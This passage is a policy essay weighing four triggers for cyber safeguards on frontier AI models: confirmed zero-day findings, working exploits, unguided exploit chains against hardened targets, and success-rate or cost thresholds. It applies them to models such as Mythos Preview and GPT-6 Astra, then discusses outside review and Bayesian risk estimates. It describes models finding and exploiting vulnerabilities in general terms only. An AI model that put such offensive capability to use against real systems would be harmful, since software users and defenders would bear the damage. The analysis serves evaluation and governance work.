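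Another argument for acting on capability before anyone misuses it is that punishing an attacker after a catastrophe comes too late. *When AI Safety Becomes a Competitive Moat*, an essay critical of restrictions on releasing models, concedes that the case for intervention is strongest when a model gives someone of modest means the one ability they lack for an attack. This supports having some trigger for safeguards, but the missing ability may be writing the exploit or running the operation, and finding a zero-day is little evidence that a model can do either.

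### Arguments against it

Ordinary tools such as fuzzers also find unknown flaws, so a rule that covered every confirmed new flaw would, if applied consistently, cover them too. Carlini and colleagues recall that when fuzzers first came into wide use, people worried that they would help attackers. Fuzzers did help attackers, but they are now a central part of defence, and the researchers expect language models to follow the same path eventually.

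However, Mythos Preview found a flaw that every fuzzer and human reviewer had missed for 16 years in FFmpeg, a program that processes video for many large services. A fuzzer also only produces crashes for people to investigate, while a strong model can explain the flaw and try to exploit it. The comparison with fuzzers is therefore a good objection to a rule about discovery but a poor one to a rule about exploits.

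The FFmpeg case also shows how little a single finding may matter. Carlini and colleagues did not consider the flaw critical and thought it would be hard to turn into a working exploit. Finding it took unusual skill, but the flaw was of almost no use to attackers. A trigger with no severity requirement would fire on flaws like this one. Adding one solves that problem but discards some evidence of how skilled the model is.

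Defenders need the same ability, and many say they need it soon. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the US policy institute CSIS, urges every organisation that uses business software to strengthen its defences, ideally within a few months. The Frontier Model Forum has told policymakers that agents able to find zero-days in critical software benefit society when used responsibly. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes the present as a "defender's window", a brief period in which AI can give defenders an advantage. The Forum's members and OpenAI sell these tools, but Mowshowitz, who does not, takes a similar view. He wrote that if OpenAI's safeguards could separate defence from attack well enough, the world would probably be safer, as far as cyber risk goes, with GPT-5.6 Sol released as quickly as possible.

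Safeguards need not take the tool away from defenders, because trusted access can exempt those a company has vetted. But the exemption is incomplete. When OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that the model was Critical, it warned that extra checks would sometimes slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including defensive security work, and could interrupt long tasks unrelated to security. Small volunteer projects may also never apply for access.

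Another objection is that discovery may be the easier part of an attack. Cheng and colleagues point out that a proof of concept shows only that someone can reach or reproduce a bug, not that an attacker could do harm with it. Irregular found that Sol, although it discovered severe zero-days, was weak at coordinating an operation and avoiding exposure. Mowshowitz thinks GPT-5.5 and Sol could each perform any single step that Mythos could, and that the danger comes from a model completing all the steps. He considers OpenAI's Critical threshold a little too high, but the right kind of threshold.

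An argument for this trigger is that models can find vulnerabilities before they can exploit them, and safeguards take time to build. Anthropic announced on 5 February 2026 that Opus 4.6 had found 500 zero-days. Its staff began using Mythos Preview, which could exploit such flaws, 19 days later. The company needed until June to finish safeguards it considered strong enough for a public release. A requirement to start preparing in February would have given it a small head start.

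How much warning a discovery trigger gives depends on where it is set. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, by the AI policy think tank IAPS, dates the first unknown vulnerability found by an AI model to 2024 and says reports stayed in the single or double digits through most of 2025. A trigger set at the first finding would have fired more than a year before models could exploit much of what they found. By February 2026, developers would have grown used to ignoring it or applied its safeguards to every model they made.

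If each finding brings expensive obligations, developers also have a reason to stop looking for vulnerabilities, or to look only briefly with poor tools. Software makers would then lose the chance to fix the flaws that these searches turn up. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all publicised their models' findings in 2026, but those findings brought them publicity and no new duties, so their behaviour is weak evidence of what they would do under an automatic trigger.

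If exploits triggered the safeguards, a developer would be similarly tempted to search for flaws without ever asking the model to exploit them. That would also hurt defenders. Anthropic's researchers only learned that the FreeBSD flaw was exploitable because the model tried to exploit it. The remedy is to make the search compulsory, with a minimum budget and an outside tester, so that a developer gains nothing by avoiding it.

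Finally, restricting one company's model achieves little if attackers can use another. *When AI Safety Becomes a Competitive Moat* argues that a release gate works only where access to models is scarce, and that cyber capability has already spread. It also argues that gates protect the profits of expensive models against cheap competitors. Aspen Digital, a policy programme, reports that a researcher has used the open-weight Kimi K3 to find new vulnerabilities in real software. If any new flaw triggered required safeguards, Kimi K3's developer would have to add them to a model that other people already run on their own machines. The objection is weaker against a rule about exploit chains, since Kimi K3 never ran arbitrary code on ExploitBench.

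### Four rules, applied to four models

The arguments depend heavily on what the trigger requires. Four versions cover most of the range:

- Rule A fires when someone other than the model confirms any new vulnerability it has found.
- Rule B fires when the model produces a working exploit for a severe new vulnerability in widely used software, even if people helped.
- Rule C fires when the model builds an exploit chain against a hardened target, using at least one zero-day, with no human guidance beyond the goal.
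- Rule D adds a number to rule B. It fires only if the model succeeds more often than a set rate, or more cheaply than a set cost.

The table applies them to the public evidence.

| Rule | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Mythos Preview | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: any confirmed new flaw | Met | Met | Met | Met |
| B: working exploit for a severe new flaw | Probably met; no severity score published | Probably met; no severity score published | Met | Met |
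| C: unguided chain, hardened target | Not met in OpenAI's tests | Not met in OpenAI's tests; role in the July break-in unclear | Met for Linux, by Anthropic's account; unclear for browsers | Met, by OpenAI's account |
| D: rule B with a set rate or cost | Insufficient evidence | Insufficient evidence | Insufficient evidence | Insufficient evidence |

Rule A does not distinguish between the four models, and it would also have covered Claude Opus 4.6 and the system behind Google's 2024 finding in SQLite. If the rule required strong restrictions, defenders would have lost general access to every leading model of 2026. If it required only light restrictions, developers could apply them to all models and skip the test.

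Rule B probably also covers all four. Irregular reported that GPT-5.5 had identified the most severe vulnerabilities that Sol found, and Irregular counts a challenge as solved only after a successful break-in. In practice, the rule would be close to OpenAI's High level, so it would have changed little for the two models OpenAI already treated as High. Defenders could still use a model to find and patch flaws but would need approval for much of the exploit work, roughly as they do now under OpenAI's arrangements.

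A trigger based on findings can also be met long after a model's release. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April, but Irregular's findings from FrontierCyber became public only in July. The rule therefore has to specify what happens in such cases, especially if the developer has published the model's weights.

Only rule C separates the models, and it does so in line with the companies' own decisions. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview, and OpenAI rated Astra Critical. But OpenAI based Astra's rating largely on the same tests that satisfy rule C, so the agreement counts for less. The evidence for both models also comes mainly from their developers. Irregular saw no successful attack by Astra on a fully hardened target, and outside testers of an early Mythos Preview found no new exploit in a properly configured sandbox.

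The main problem with rule C is that "hardened" is too vague. Mythos Preview built its Linux chains from an ordinary user's account on the machine, but failed to exploit Linux from another machine. Both attempts were against hardened systems. A usable version of the rule would therefore list the targets, their settings and the attacker's starting position in advance, and an outside tester would run the searches. For example, it could specify the current public release of a browser with its sandbox on, attacked through a web page. Of the four rules, this one would restrict defenders least, because models that only find flaws would stay widely available.

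### Putting a number on success or cost

Unlike all the other rules, Rule D addresses the possibility that a single success is a fluke. It also has precedents. Jackson and colleagues cite the policy of the AI company Magic, whose threshold includes a model that makes finding new zero-days at least ten times cheaper for a malicious expert. In the scenario behind Meta's former Cyber 2 threshold, a model had to find and exploit flaws that would take expert teams a month or more to find, and do so either quickly or for much less than the black-market price.

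The cost has to include the failures:

*cost per exploit = total spent on all runs ÷ number of working exploits*

In OpenAI's browser test, for example, Astra took 41 hours in total and could use up to 64 subagents, which makes at most about 2,600 agent-hours. At an invented price of $20 an hour, the exploit chain cost no more than about $52,000. Suppose a human team would spend $1 million on the same chain. Magic's tenfold test would then set the threshold at $100,000, and Astra's cost would be well below it. But if OpenAI had also spent $52,000 on each of nine other targets and failed on all of them, the cost per exploit would be about $520,000, and Astra would not meet the threshold. OpenAI has published neither the price nor the number of failures.

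Irregular's figures come closest to what the rule requires. Astra solved 38% of the FrontierCyber challenges, and OpenAI reports that Astra's cost per success across Irregular's tests was about a third of Sol's. Without a dollar figure for Sol, readers can't convert that ratio into dollars. Some FrontierCyber challenges also allow the model to use a known vulnerability, so the 38% is not a zero-day success rate. Any zero-day success rate would also depend on the targets, because the same model would score higher on neglected programs than on browsers.

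"Success rate" can also mean how reliably a finished exploit works. Cheng and colleagues note that an attacker may get only one attempt, so buyers value exploits that work every time. A model that writes one perfectly reliable exploit in a hundred tries may be more useful to a spy than a model that writes fifty unreliable ones.

Cheng and colleagues also measured how much money models could steal in simulated attacks on smart contracts, which are programs that hold and move cryptocurrency. The test used 12 attacks that first occurred after the models' training data ended. Mythos Preview took the equivalent of $35 million, compared with about $20 million for the next-best model. A threshold in stolen dollars would be closer to actual harm than a count of flaws. But the total depends on how much money the chosen contracts held, and few other kinds of software have such a clear dollar value.

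Rule D's effect on defenders would depend on where the cost limit was set. A strict limit would soon cover nearly every model, because computing gets cheaper and models use it more efficiently. The limit would therefore need regular revision, which would restore some of the discretion that a fixed trigger was meant to remove.

### A finding that triggers outside review

A finding can also trigger an investigation without determining in advance whether safeguards are required. The Frontier Model Forum already describes thresholds as points at which developers need more scrutiny, more safeguards or both, and Google's alert works this way inside the company. The change would be to include people from outside the company in the investigation.

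Rule B would be a sensible trigger for such a review, since rule A would trigger one for every model. Reviewers would need unpublished records of the number of attempts, the computing cost, the help people gave, the defences switched on and the failures. They could then apply rule D, or judge whether the exploit was a fluke, before recommending safeguards, more tests or no action.

OpenAI's policy paper supports independent assessments and stronger public institutions to test models before release. Mowshowitz suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic run their tests on each other's models, and on Gemini if possible, because scores from one company's private tests mean little on their own. But rivals would have a stake in the results and would handle details of unfixed flaws. A government body or a firm like Irregular seems a safer choice, provided the developer cannot withdraw access if it dislikes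 the results.

The main drawback for defenders would be the wait. As a rough guide, the government-approved preview of Sol in June delayed the general release by 13 days. A fixed deadline would keep a slow review from becoming an unofficial ban. But reviewers may still make the same vague judgements that developers make now, although with better information and less money at stake.

Uren (2026), in *Mythos Fallout, U.S. Government Weighs AI Model Regulation*, urged the US government to watch and learn for a while before adopting strict, inflexible rules. Reviews fit that advice because each would add evidence that could inform a later, firmer rule.

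### Precaution when nobody can rule the threshold out

OpenAI treated Astra as possibly Critical in August because it could not rule that level out. If a zero-day finding automatically triggered safeguards, a developer could avoid them by not testing. Requiring developers to follow OpenAI's practice would reverse that incentive, because a developer that ran no tests would have no evidence that its model was below the threshold and would have to add the safeguards. To avoid them, it would have to test carefully and show that the model was below the threshold.

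False alarms hurt defenders because some models that never reached the threshold will arrive late or refuse legitimate work. OpenAI says it delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened the protections, and that model turned out to be Critical. With GPT-5.3-Codex, the company never had definitive evidence that the precaution was necessary.

A precautionary approach also needs a standard for ruling out a capability. A few failed runs would be too little evidence, and certainty is impossible, so a framework could set the number of targets, the budget and the level of confidence in advance. When OpenAI previewed Sol in June, it placed the model below Critical but still added stronger safeguards and chose a phased release, citing the limits of its benchmarks.

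### Treating a finding as one piece of evidence

Jackson and colleagues object to thresholds based on capability tests alone, and propose estimating risk with a Bayesian network. This is a diagram of linked factors, such as a model's skill, an attacker's resources and the strength of defences, with a probability for each. New evidence about one factor changes the estimates for the others. Jackson and colleagues have applied the method to phishing, not zero-days, but its arithmetic shows how much a zero-day finding should count.

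In an invented example, testers think there is a 10% chance that a new model can build exploit chains against hardened targets. Nearly all leading models find some new flaw, so suppose a model with that ability does so 99% of the time and one without it 90% of the time. After a finding, the probability is:

*(0.10 × 0.99) ÷ (0.10 × 0.99 + 0.90 × 0.90) ≈ 11%*

The finding has barely changed the estimate. If the model produces a working exploit for a severe new flaw, which 90% of models with the ability would do and 20% of those without it, the probability rises to 33%. Even a real flaw is weak evidence that a model is dangerous if almost any model could have found it.

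A threshold on estimated risk could spare defenders some restrictions, because evidence of good defences would lower the estimate. But the estimate depends on probabilities that people have to supply, often by guessing, and a developer that wanted a lower estimate could adjust several of them slightly without anyone noticing. Publishing the probabilities would help others spot such adjustments.

### Judging models against what others already offer

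The Frontier Model Forum suggests comparing a new model with a reference model to see whether the new one is a material change. Irregular reasoned similarly in July, when it treated Sol's worst findings as evidence of an ability the previous generation already had. Under this approach, a zero-day finding matters only if existing models could not have made it.

This does defenders little harm, since they would rarely lose access to something attackers could get elsewhere. It also answers the complaint about release gates. But developers can then use each release to justify the next. If GPT-5.5 reaches the public before anyone notices what it can do, Sol looks harmless by comparison, and the next model only has to seem no more dangerous than Sol.

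A fixed baseline prevents this drift. In its biological tests, Anthropic compares a model's help with the tools available in 2023, when AI was much weaker. A cyber threshold could use a similar baseline, though it would eventually restrict abilities that everyone has. A compromise would be to compare new models only with open-weight ones. Nobody can withdraw those, whereas a rival's hosted model may have safeguards or be taken offline.

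Under that compromise, finding flaws would no longer trigger required safeguards, since people already do it with Kimi K3, but building exploit chains still would. In May 2026, Cheng and colleagues predicted that models at the level of Mythos Preview would become widely available within 6 to 12 months. If they are right and those models include open-weight ones, the threshold would stop covering exploit chains by about May 2027, even if defenders had not yet fixed their software.
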